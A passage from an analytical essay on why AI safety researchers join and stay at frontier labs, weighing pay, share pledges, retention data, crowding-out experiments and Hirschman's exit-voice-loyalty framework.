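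The corners of the grid may also be nearly empty. *The Retransformation of Soldiers' Identities* describes a survey that classified how more than 2,600 leaders in the Swiss Armed Forces saw their work, as a calling, profession, career or job. Depending on age, only 5.6 to 7.3 percent saw it as a calling, and 1.8 to 3.3 percent as just a job. Among the career military, 54.7 percent saw it as a profession. If safety staff are similar, most are near the middle of the motive scale, caring about good work for its own sake and expecting good pay for it. The table is least informative about these people, and predictions about them would have to rest mostly on the loyalty column.

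Finally, the grid leaves out how easily a person could find another job, which mattered greatly among the Air Force engineers. Brookings attributed AI researchers' influence to their scarcity, and cited one technologist's guess that perhaps a hundred people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. A pay-driven researcher whom every lab wants to hire may object more freely than a mission-driven junior colleague whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Any comparison between the cells would therefore have to be among people with similar job prospects. Otherwise, the effect of having other options could look like the effect of conviction.

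## What draws safety staff to the labs and keeps them there?

A researcher would have to know why safety staff took their jobs to place them on the grid before they act. No published survey appears to have asked the safety staff of a frontier lab this question. The available evidence is a few interviews, along with figures on pay, charitable pledges and staff turnover. Most of the figures cover whole companies, in which safety staff are a small minority.

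### What people in the field have said

People who survey the AI safety community have mostly asked about opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts, but the interviewer wanted to learn which views of AI risk they shared, not why they had chosen their work. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* similarly covers the views and personal traits of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its respondents came from more than twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also universities and small nonprofits, so the results don't describe lab staff in particular.

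AE Studio found that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) within five years, but wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did. If researchers misjudge each other's opinions on the field's most discussed question, they may also misjudge each other's motives, so one employee's account of why "everyone here" joined is weak evidence.

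These projects also missed people who came to safety work from other fields. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic regularly hires experts in sensitive subjects to test its models for dangerous knowledge and improve its defences. A specialist in biological weapons may take such a job without having belonged to the AI safety community, and may compare its pay and purpose with those of a government laboratory.

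Journalists have asked researchers about their motives more directly, though they focus on famous ones. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers said they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the company went public. Others feared that AI would soon automate their work, and wanted to sell their expertise while it still paid well.

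A safety researcher could want computing power and influence for the sake of the mission. Someone who wants to examine the inside of the most capable models usually has to work for a company that owns one. But an ambitious scientist would want the same things, just as the Air Force engineers wanted an employer who would use their training. A person who says "I came for access to the models" may fear the models or find them fascinating, and many people probably feel both.

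Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic* that Anthropic had perhaps the most ideologically devoted staff of any model developer, and that some researchers called it "cultish". Dario Amodei talks to employees every month about the future of AI, at events known as "Dario Vision Quests". The devotion could have drawn people to Anthropic or developed after they arrived.

The venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary suggested that lab employees may be more willing than their executives to make sacrifices for their values. Employees at several labs confirmed the general argument, but it flatters them, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

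### The interview about mission and money

Axios reported that an employee nominated for the task conducts Anthropic's values interview, using suggested questions. This may explain why some applicants remembered the question about the stock going to zero, while others remembered a milder one about safety measures that reduce revenue. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they responded.

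Two former employees told Axios that the question about the stock was not previously part of the interview process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, show that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has held a culture interview "since day one", but its earliest employees may never have been asked about the stock. There was also much less stock to lose when they joined.

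The question about a moral quandary is probably the better of the two, because an interviewer can probe the details of a past decision and sometimes check them. A candidate can say they would accept a hypothetical loss without having to give anything up. Anthropic has not published the answers or compared them with what its employees later did.

### What the labs pay

The best-known pay figures, the salaries of up to $405,000 that Fore reported in August 2026, were for software engineering jobs, not safety jobs. At the time, Anthropic had more than 500 openings, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

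AlgeriaTech's *A Niche That Became Mission-Critical in Eighteen Months* estimates that senior interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, often earn over $1 million a year if they have strong publication records. The estimate comes from a single technology site, but it is compatible with the packages of $5 million or more that Brookings reported for standout researchers of all kinds.

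Salary is often the smaller part of the package. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, described how quickly AI companies had risen in value. A Fortune headline the next month put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of $1.5 million per worker, almost four times the top salary in Anthropic's engineering advertisement.

Independent safety organisations are mostly nonprofits, which have no shares to grant, and government institutes generally must follow public-sector pay rules. Comparing advertised salaries would therefore understate how much more the labs pay, because it leaves out shares. It would also miss the risk, since shares in a private company may turn out to be worth far more or far less than the recruiter suggests.

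### A choice between a lab and a nonprofit

A large pay difference can reveal little about what draws a researcher to a lab. In a hypothetical case, a lab offers a safety researcher $750,000 a year ($350,000 in salary and $400,000 in shares), which is $550,000 more than the $200,000 a nonprofit offers.

Let $W$ be how much more the researcher values the work at the lab than the work at the nonprofit, in dollars a year. It is negative for someone who prefers the nonprofit's work. If $G$ is the amount by which the lab's pay exceeds the nonprofit's, the researcher joins the lab when

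$$W + G > 0$$

The table applies this rule to four invented researchers, first at the actual pay and then at two lower levels of lab pay.

| Researcher | $W$ | Lab pays $550,000 more | Lab pays $250,000 more | Lab pays $50,000 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks safety work does more good inside a lab | +$100,000 | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Ben has no preference | $0 | Lab | Lab | Nonprofit |
| Chloe thinks the nonprofit's work does more good | −$300,000 | Lab | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
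| Dev thinks the same, and cares about it more | −$600,000 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |

At the actual pay, Ana, Ben and Chloe all join the lab. An observer learns only that each has a $W$ above −$550,000. That range includes people who would have joined for less than the nonprofit pays and people who think the job is the wrong one. Dev's choice is more informative because he gave up $550,000 a year. As the labs pay more, an observer can infer less from someone's decision to join and more from a decision to decline.

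Even Dev may not be driven by the mission. He may want to publish his research, which a nonprofit is more likely to allow. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cited studies in which industry research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that forbade it. Twenty percent of the lab's package is $150,000, so a wish to publish could explain more than a quarter of what Dev gave up. He may also want shorter hours or dislike San Francisco.

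One could make the opposite mistake with Chloe and think she is driven by pay, because she took a job she thought less useful. Suppose she plans to donate a quarter of her shares, or $100,000 a year, and the lab matches her gift share for share. Her chosen charity gets $200,000 a year, as much as the nonprofit would have paid her. She could reasonably decide that this does more good than her own work at the nonprofit would. If the lab cut its pay, she might leave, as might someone who wanted a bigger house, but her reason would be that she could no longer give as much away.

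Companies' decisions are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic lost contracts after it refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for computer security. Axios noted that neither decision clearly reduced overall revenue, and Anthropic's Claude app became the most downloaded in American app stores after the dispute with the military. An employee who applauded these decisions could have cared about the mission, the value of their shares, or both.

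### What founders and employees have pledged

Charitable pledges should be better evidence, because they involve giving up money. Anthropic's seven cofounders announced in January 2026 that they would give away 80 percent of their wealth. In the essay announcing the pledge, Dario Amodei argued that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society", and that the rich have an obligation to help prevent it.

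Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledges are described in the company's share-sale filing as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients left open. When the shares went on sale in November, at $83 each, the pledges were worth $112 billion. The remaining 20 percent would be worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion per founder. Sataua also calculated that a founder who keeps 2 percent of his or her original stake still helps decide how the founders' controlling share is voted, so the founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their influence. The pledge, if they keep it, would be an enormous gift, but it would not show whether they would give up control of the company if safety required it.

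Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares through the company's equity donation programme. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion.

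Those two estimates allow a rough calculation that Canelakes did not make. If the company matches every pledged share at one of the two rates, employees with the three-for-one match must account for about two thirds of the pledged stock. That is consistent with early employees being more committed to giving, but they also tend to have more shares, and with the three-for-one match, charity receives four shares for each one they give.

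The match also means that donors may still have a financial bias. An employee who pledges a share no longer gains personally when its price rises, but their charity gains four times the increase. If a delayed launch lowers the share price by $10, the charity loses $40 for each share that a longer-serving employee has pledged. A devoted donor could find that loss harder to accept than a smaller bonus.

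A pledge also does not show which cause the employee cares about. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that global health and animal welfare nonprofits were preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff. An employee who gives to them is willing to give up money for a cause, but may have no strong views on AI safety and no particular loyalty to the lab or the field. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is also too early to know how many will give more than they have pledged.

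### Who stays, and who moves where

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that 80 percent of new employees at Anthropic stayed for two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta (SignalFire, 2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

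SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its culture, including researchers' autonomy and the absence of "title politics". That may be right, but DeepMind, a Google subsidiary with no shares of its own to sell to the public, kept almost as many people. Legal restraints may also have helped some companies keep staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were trying to hold elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar people from working for a competitor.

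The 80 percent retention rate is not obviously exceptional for engineers either, so it doesn't require a special explanation such as devotion to a mission. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 percent. If that is an annual rate and applies equally to everyone, 83 percent would remain after two years. The comparison is rough, since new employees usually leave more readily than established ones and the SignalFire figures come from different years.

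The eight-to-one ratio is harder to dismiss, though SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for OpenAI's larger size, which gives OpenAI more engineers to lose. The ratio is also consistent with several motives, since Anthropic offered a safety mission, a growing reputation and shares that could rise in value.

SignalFire's 2026 report gives no retention rates for individual labs, although the firm was still quoting the 80 percent retention rate in January of that year, along with a 95 percent acceptance rate for Anthropic's job offers. The report found that the labs' staffing increasingly resembled that of large technology companies, with similar sales and marketing departments.

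More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026.

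A company that hires quickly will have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its people leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic since 2022, and by 97 percent at OpenAI. If 22 people join Anthropic for each one who leaves, it gains 21 people per departure, so a staff of 100 that grew by 152 in a year would have lost about 7. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. These estimates are approximate because they combine average growth over several years with ratios for a single year. They suggest that Anthropic did lose people more slowly than OpenAI, but by a factor of about three, not the nearly four that the ratios alone imply.

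None of these figures separates safety staff from their colleagues. SignalFire counted all employees, and Zeki grouped safety researchers with everyone else who does research or advanced engineering. AlgeriaTech put dedicated safety research at roughly 4 percent of AI positions at frontier labs. If safety researchers were also 4 percent of the Anthropic employees SignalFire counted, and 80 percent of the others stayed, overall retention would have been about 77 percent even if every safety researcher had left. Safety researchers probably made up a larger share of Anthropic's early staff, but their retention could still differ greatly from everyone else's without showing up in the total.

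### How staff answered Meta's offers

Meta's job offers in the summer of 2025 were a natural test of whether researchers at other labs put mission or pay first. According to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, including to people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Sanders and Schneier cited a reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had cofounded a start-up.

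Dario Amodei said that his employees were staying even though he would not match competing offers. This is the most direct evidence that Anthropic's staff put something ahead of immediate pay, but it comes from a chief executive who was competing for staff at the time. Nobody has published the figures needed for a proper test, which are the number and size of the offers and how many people accepted, preferably with safety staff counted separately.

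Staying may also have been the profitable choice. Fore reported that investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion before talks in January 2026 put it at $350 billion. The public share sale that November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Shares granted at the $183 billion valuation had become worth roughly eight times as much, before accounting for new shares issued in the meantime. Employees couldn't have known this when Meta approached them, but they could have hoped for it. Someone who believed in Anthropic's mission because they expected AI to transform the world also had reason to think its shares were cheap.

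Axios reported that several of the people Meta recruited soon left, some for OpenAI. Their departures resemble the high turnover Moskos saw among soldiers recruited with money, though researchers leave new employers for many reasons, including disappointment with the work.

### Before and after the money

When someone joined may therefore be a better guide to their motive than whether they stayed. In spring 2023 investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion, less than 1/300 of its value in November 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire's 80 percent retention figure covers people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023. They joined a small company whose shares might have become worthless, and many could have earned more reliable money at Google or Meta.

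These people are now a small minority of the staff. AlgeriaTech put Anthropic's headcount at no more than about 1,100 through much of 2025, and Pollard reported 5,300 employees in November 2026. Even if nobody left, about four in five had joined since. (Fore's figure of "more than 2,500" in August 2026 was probably out of date, since AlgeriaTech had already counted about 4,585 in February.) The retention rate that people often quote as proof of Anthropic's culture is therefore weak evidence about most of its current employees, whom the company hired after its value had become common knowledge.

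Dario Amodei's reported worry that some newer employees come for the money fits this history. DeepMind has a similar divide, although its longer-serving employees' complaint is about research. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, which Zeki's researchers thought had weakened one of the lab's main attractions. These employees sound most like Moskos's professionals.

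Early entry is an imperfect measure of commitment to safety. People who worked on AI risk at nonprofits or universities before any lab would pay them well probably had little financial reason to do so. But someone who joined a lab in 2021 could have expected to profit from it, and founders and early employees often accept low pay for a chance at a large fortune later. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, offered a different kind of evidence. He recalled that he and Dario Amodei had discussed which charities could do the most good while sharing a car as doctoral students. Pollard reported the story from a public discussion in 2025, by which time Kaplan had reason to tell it, but their friends from those years could confirm whether charity interested them before they had money.

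Joining late does not prove indifference either. A student who was fifteen when Anthropic opened could not have joined early, and many people became worried about AI only after using systems that did not exist in 2021. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 and resigned over safety after four months, before any of his shares had vested. Employers and researchers who inferred safety staff's motives from when they joined would have misjudged his.

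## Does high pay weaken commitment to a mission?

Dario Amodei's reported worry about newer employees concerns who applies. Moskos had the same worry about recruits who enlisted for money, but he also believed that market pay taught people already serving to treat the service as a job. He did not separate the two effects, though a lab would have to respond to them differently. It can try to screen out less committed applicants attracted by high pay, but screening won't help if the pay erodes the commitment of existing staff, because a researcher who was sincere in the interview may care less after a few years of high pay.

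Economists and psychologists have studied the two effects separately, almost always with far smaller sums than a lab pays.

### Payment and people who already care

Crowding out occurs when payment for a task weakens a person's own motive for doing it. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made the idea famous in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where people donated blood, with the United States, where many sold it. Titmuss argued that a market in blood discourages people who would have given it out of concern for strangers. He also argued that a market changes who supplies blood, because it attracts sellers who need the money and therefore have a reason to hide an illness.

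A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of payment. Mellström and Johannesson tried to isolate it with an experiment in Sweden, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008). They offered some people 50 kronor, about $7, for becoming blood donors. The offer cut the share of women who agreed by almost half but made no clear difference among men. Other participants could give the 50 kronor to a charity, and this option eliminated the drop among women.

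The classic laboratory experiment on the subject is the psychologist Edward Deci's from 1971, which *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes. College students played with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving it and the other group nothing. In the third, he paid nobody and measured how long the students kept playing when they were free to stop. The students he had paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

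Deci's explanation was that people infer their own motives partly as an outsider would, from what they did and what they got for it. A student who was paid to solve puzzles concludes that he did it for the money, and so has less reason to continue without it. If this is right, a safety researcher whose job offered both a mission and high pay may find it as hard as an outsider would to tell which one persuaded him to take it.

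Psychologists soon found cases where the effect did not appear. Students kept their interest in the task if they received a fixed sum regardless of performance, or if they learned of the reward only after they had finished. Praise increased their interest. Critics also pointed out that these experiments usually gave a reward only once, which is a poor guide to the long-run effect of repeated rewards. This is a serious problem for applying the results to salaries. Deci also measured what people did after the payments had stopped, whereas most employees are still being paid.

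Gneezy and Rustichini studied how hard people work while the payment is still on offer. They paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each (a shekel was worth a little under 30 American cents) to attend a 45-minute session and answer fifty questions from a kind of IQ test. They split the students into four groups of forty, each with a different rate of extra pay.

| Extra pay for each correct answer | Average number of correct answers |
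|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

Students did worse with the tiny payment than with no payment, and better with either of the two larger payments. The higher of these was three times the lower, but students did no better with it. Differences between individuals were bigger than any of these effects. According to Decision Science News, the best and worst students within each of the two well-paid groups were as many as 34 answers apart.

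In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs promised one percent of their takings collected 154, and pairs promised ten percent collected 219. Even with the larger payment, students collected slightly less than the unpaid pairs, which suggests that money is a weaker replacement for volunteers' own motivation when the task has an obvious moral purpose.

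The two economists concluded that offering people money changes how they see the situation. Students who were offered money saw themselves as workers rather than as people doing their best on a test or helping a charity, and they judged that three cents was not worth the effort.

Employers may not anticipate this. Gneezy and Rustichini promised 53 other students one shekel for each correct answer by a test-taker, and let them offer the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it. The vast majority made the offer. Based on the averages in the table, an employer would have earned 28.4 shekels by paying nothing, but only 20.8 after paying the test-taker.

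There is some evidence from real jobs too. In *When financial incentives backfire*, a 2020 study of community health workers in Uganda, researchers randomly assigned some workers to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, and others to deliver it free. The sellers visited fewer households, although they had more to gain from each visit. But many people would rather give medicine to their neighbours than sell it, so the sellers may have been put off by having to charge for it rather than by the profit.

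Small payments do the most damage in these experiments, but the labs' high pay could still weaken commitment. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don’t pay the highly motivated too much*, noted that this literature offers two conflicting rules, "pay enough or don't pay at all" and "pay, but not too much". They expected crowding out to be more likely among people who start with strong motivation, since they have more of it to lose. If so, the most committed safety researchers would be the most susceptible.

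### Pay and the people who apply

The economist Frederico Finan explained the other effect to Government Executive (2013). An employer who offers a penny can be sure that whoever takes the job loves it, while one who offers $100,000 gets many more applicants, including people who want the money.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi tested this during a government recruitment drive in Mexico (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues ran a similar experiment with health workers in Zambia (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020), as did Deserranno with health promoters in Uganda (*Financial Incentives as Signals*, 2019). The researchers all randomized which advertisement people saw.

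| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Community development agent for the federal government | Community health worker in the civil service | Part-time health promoter for BRAC, a large charity |
| What the advertisements varied | Monthly pay of 5,000 or 3,750 pesos (about $500 or $375) | Emphasis on a career or on serving the community | Monthly earnings of "up to" 200,000 shillings, "up to" 30,000, or "at least" 7,000 |
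| Sample | 2,254 applicants at 106 sites | 1,585 interviewed applicants in 48 districts | 4,863 women who could apply |
| Applicants' public spirit | Slightly higher with the higher pay | Somewhat lower with the career poster, but chance could explain the difference | Women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply at the highest pay |

The Mexican applicants answered a standard questionnaire on public service motivation, covering such things as civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, from the research network J-PAL, reports that those who saw the higher wage scored 0.09 standard deviations higher. That is enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The higher-wage group also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22 percent more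 in their previous jobs.

So the government got more capable applicants, and the questionnaire showed no loss of public spirit. Applicants may have exaggerated their virtues to get the job, and higher pay would have given them more reason to. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of this in the answers and found none, but they had no direct check on the applicants' sincerity.

The Zambian experiment is about ambition more than pay, since neither recruitment poster mentioned a wage. One invited people to "gain skills and boost your career" and the other asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Ashraf and colleagues measured applicants' public spirit by whether they meant to stay in the community and how closely they identified with it. The average was 2.34 with the career poster and 2.51 with the community poster, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the posters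 had made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. This result is therefore too weak to support the economists' statement that career opportunities attract less prosocial applicants.

Their results on the people hired are more convincing. The selection panels chose mainly by ability, and the ablest applicants in the two recruitment groups were equally public-spirited. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work came from who they were rather than what they had to gain. Those recruited with the career poster visited 29 percent more households, and the share of underweight young children in the places they served was 25 percent lower.

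In Uganda, higher advertised earnings put off the people BRAC most wanted and changed how women saw the job. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports a separate test of the leaflets, in which about 40 percent of women in the comparison group thought that earning money and other private goals came before improving health. The highest earnings figure raised this share by 7 percentage points. It also attracted three applicants per post, compared with two for the lowest figure, but the women it recruited did less of the health work and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

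Some of the promoters may have quit for reasons unrelated to their values. The leaflets all described the same job, and few promoters could have earned the 200,000 shillings that the most attractive leaflet presented as possible. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding on quitting as an example of what happens when recruits learn that a job pays less than they expected.

### Why the field experiments disagree

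One likely reason for the difference is how much applicants knew about the job. Many of the Ugandan women knew little about the promoter's job, so they used the pay to guess its purpose. Mexican applicants were considering a government programme in poor districts, and a third more pay was unlikely to make them think it was a business.

The effect of higher pay may also depend on whether able people in the area tend to be public-spirited. Dal Bó and colleagues model this by assuming that someone takes a public job if the wage, plus the value they place on serving, is at least what they could earn elsewhere. The invented figures below show how raising the wage from 500 to 700 can have opposite effects in two towns.

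| | Value placed on serving | Earnings elsewhere | Lowest wage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Town A** | | | |
| First resident | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Second resident | 200 | 700 | 500 |
| Third resident | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
| **Town B** | | | |
| First resident | 100 | 700 | 600 |
| Second resident | 200 | 700 | 500 |
| Third resident | 300 | 700 | 400 |

At a wage of 500, the first two residents of Town A apply, and they value serving at 150 on average. At 700, the third resident, who cares most about serving but has the best-paid alternative, also applies, and the average rises to 200. In Town B, where everyone has the same alternative, the same wage increase brings in the resident who cares least, and the average falls from 250 to 200. Town A resembles the Mexican result. Higher pay raises applicants' average commitment there only because earnings elsewhere increase more from one resident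 to the next than the value they place on serving. If those earnings increased less, the most committed resident would already have applied at the lower wage.

Ashraf and colleagues made a related argument about the most able Zambian applicants. Someone with excellent exam results could expect to do well in private work, so if they applied for a modest post in a village clinic, they probably cared about the village. This reasoning holds only if the job pays talented people less than they could get elsewhere.

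### A model of motivated workers

A committed workforce also affects how much employers decide to pay. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, economists at the London School of Economics, worked out how in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*.

A worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort $e$, which is also the probability of success, and the effort costs him $e^2/2$. Success is worth $\pi$ to the employer. It is worth $\theta$ to the worker, who cares about the mission, and the employer can add a bonus $b$ for success. The worker therefore chooses $e$ to maximise

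$$e(b+\theta) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

which gives $e = b + \theta$. A unit of conviction produces as much effort as a unit of money. The employer keeps $\pi - b$ when the project succeeds, and so chooses $b$ to maximise $(\pi - b)(b + \theta)$. If $\theta$ is smaller than $\pi$ and the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere, the best choice is

$$b = \frac{\pi - \theta}{2}, \qquad e = \frac{\pi + \theta}{2}$$

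There is also a small fixed wage, which does not affect effort and is left out below. With $\pi = 1$, the results are:

| Worker | θ | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the mission | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Committed to the mission | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Formerly committed; the employer has changed the mission and kept the old bonus | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
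| The same worker after the employer adjusts the bonus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The committed worker gets a smaller bonus than the worker who never cared about the mission, but works harder. If the employer then adopts a mission he doesn't care about, his effort falls by more than half, to below the other worker's, because his bonus was set for someone with a conviction he no longer has. Raising the bonus recovers some of the loss, but the employer still ends up with about half of its original gain.

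The employer's gain is $(\pi + \theta)^2/4$, so the employer benefits from changing the mission only if the change increases $\pi$ by more than it reduces $\theta$. In the example, the new mission would have to be at least 40 percent more valuable to the employer. Besley and Ghatak used this to explain why public bureaucracies resist reforms that make financial sense. They also noted that applicants who expect an employer to drift from its mission will be harder to recruit, which is an argument for giving trustees, like those at Anthropic, some power to protect the mission.

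Pay cannot weaken conviction in this model, because the two economists treat conviction ($\theta$) as fixed. Even so, the employers with the hardest-working staff would pay the smallest bonuses, because staff who believe in the mission need less financial incentive. Moskos saw pay rise as commitment seemed to fall, and blamed the pay. The armed services may instead have raised pay because they could no longer rely on conviction or the draft to fill their ranks.

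The formulas change when workers have good offers elsewhere, as many AI researchers do. Suppose a rival's job would be worth 0.32 to the worker after subtracting the cost of his effort. To keep him, the employer must make $(b+\theta)^2/2$ equal to 0.32, so $b + \theta$ has to be 0.8. The indifferent worker now needs a bonus of 0.8 and the committed one a bonus of 0.4. Both put in an effort of 0.8, so commitment no longer makes anyone work harder, but it lets the employer pay half as much. If the mission then changes and the bonus doesn't, staying is worth only 0.08 to the formerly committed worker, and he leaves.

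This second version fits a frontier lab better, and it could explain how Anthropic could refuse to match Meta's offers and still keep its staff. But in both versions the employer and the worker want the same project to succeed, whereas a safety researcher may think the best outcome of his project is a finding that stops a launch. The worker in the model also can't object to a change he dislikes; he can only work less or leave.

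### What carries over to a frontier lab

In the hypothetical choice between a lab and a nonprofit, the lab paid nearly four times as much, while the higher wage offered by the Mexican government was only a third more than the lower one. None of these experiments can show what happens at the labs' level of pay, so what follows is inferred from how the effects seem to work.

Crowding out is probably the smaller worry. Intrinsic motivation fell mostly when people received small payments for performing a particular task, while a lab's salaries are large and mostly fixed. The value of shares depends on the company's success, but an ordinary researcher's effort hardly affects the price. In that respect, shares are closer to a fixed payment of uncertain value than to Deci's reward for solving a puzzle.

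The finding about unexpected rewards suggests that timing matters too. Anthropic's earliest employees can remember choosing the work before the shares were worth so much, but recent recruits cannot. If people infer their motives from their circumstances, the same wealth should harm the early employees' sense of mission less than the recruits'.

Anthropic's programme for matching donated shares may also help, since payment no longer deterred the Swedish women once they could give it away. The effect probably depends on whether employees think the company is sincere. Cassar and Meier argued in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* that workers treat an employer's charitable gestures as evidence of what kind of employer it is, and that these gestures can backfire when they seem intended to increase profit.

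The effect of high pay on who applies is a bigger concern. The Zambian clinics could count on their most able applicants to care about the work, because those people had given up better prospects to apply. A lab that pays more than almost any other employer can't assume this and has to rely on interviews instead.

High pay could also make a lab look like any other business and put off some of the people its safety team most needs, as it put off some applicants in Uganda. Most safety researchers know far more about the labs than the Ugandan women knew about the promoter's job, so they have less need to judge a lab by the salary it offers. People from other fields, such as biosecurity, may know less. A lab could test this cheaply by choosing at random which of its job advertisements lead with the salary and which with the mission, as the researchers in Zambia did with their posters, and then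 comparing the applicants' past donations and unpaid work.

Shares can also change what people do without changing how much they care. Suppose a researcher would give up to $100,000 to delay a launch she considers unsafe, and expects the delay to lower the share price by five percent. If she holds $1 million in shares, she would lose $50,000, so she argues for the delay. If she holds $10 million, she would lose $500,000 and may say nothing. Her commitment is the same in both cases, and she would score the same on a questionnaire like the one in Mexico.

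## Are committed people more likely to speak up or to stay silent?

Moskos expected committed members to trust their leaders and take any grievance to them in private. Many writers on whistleblowing instead assume that the people who care most about a purpose will be the first to object when someone abandons it. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how both could be true.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

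In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, the people who belong to it or buy from it can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which remained bad even though shippers could send their goods by lorry instead. He argued that the shippers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest. A lab could lose its most worried safety researchers in the same way.

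Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It can help an organisation by keeping critics inside long enough to repair it. But managers have more reason to heed a complaint from someone who might leave, and they can safely ignore someone who never will. Loyalty therefore strengthens voice when it delays exit without ruling it out.

Hirschman also described a trap for members of organisations whose failures harm everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, so she may stay to prevent something worse. Suppose she believes that her presence reduces the expected harm by one percent. If the harm doubles, so does the good she thinks she does by staying, so the case for resigning gets weaker as the policy gets worse. This reasoning works only if her estimate is right, and she has a motive to overestimate her influence,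 because without it she would only be helping to run the war.

Hirschman's main example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, expecting their objections without having to act on them. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had listened. Loyalty had kept the doubters from leaving, but their objections no longer threatened the policy.

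Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, begins with a more recent case. James Mattis, a retired general, served for two years as Donald Trump's defense secretary despite profound disagreements over foreign policy, and then resigned. From outside, it is hard to tell whether loyalty made his private objections more effective during those two years or only delayed his departure.

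### Evidence that commitment leads to dissent

The best evidence on real whistleblowers comes from the United States Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment and regularly surveys them. Brewer and Selden (1998), in *Whistle Blowers in the Federal Civil Service*, used its data to examine whether whistleblowers have public service motivation. They found that federal whistleblowers were concerned for the public interest, performed well, and reported high job commitment and satisfaction. This differs greatly from some employers' descriptions of whistleblowers as disgruntled, although much of the evidence is self-reported.

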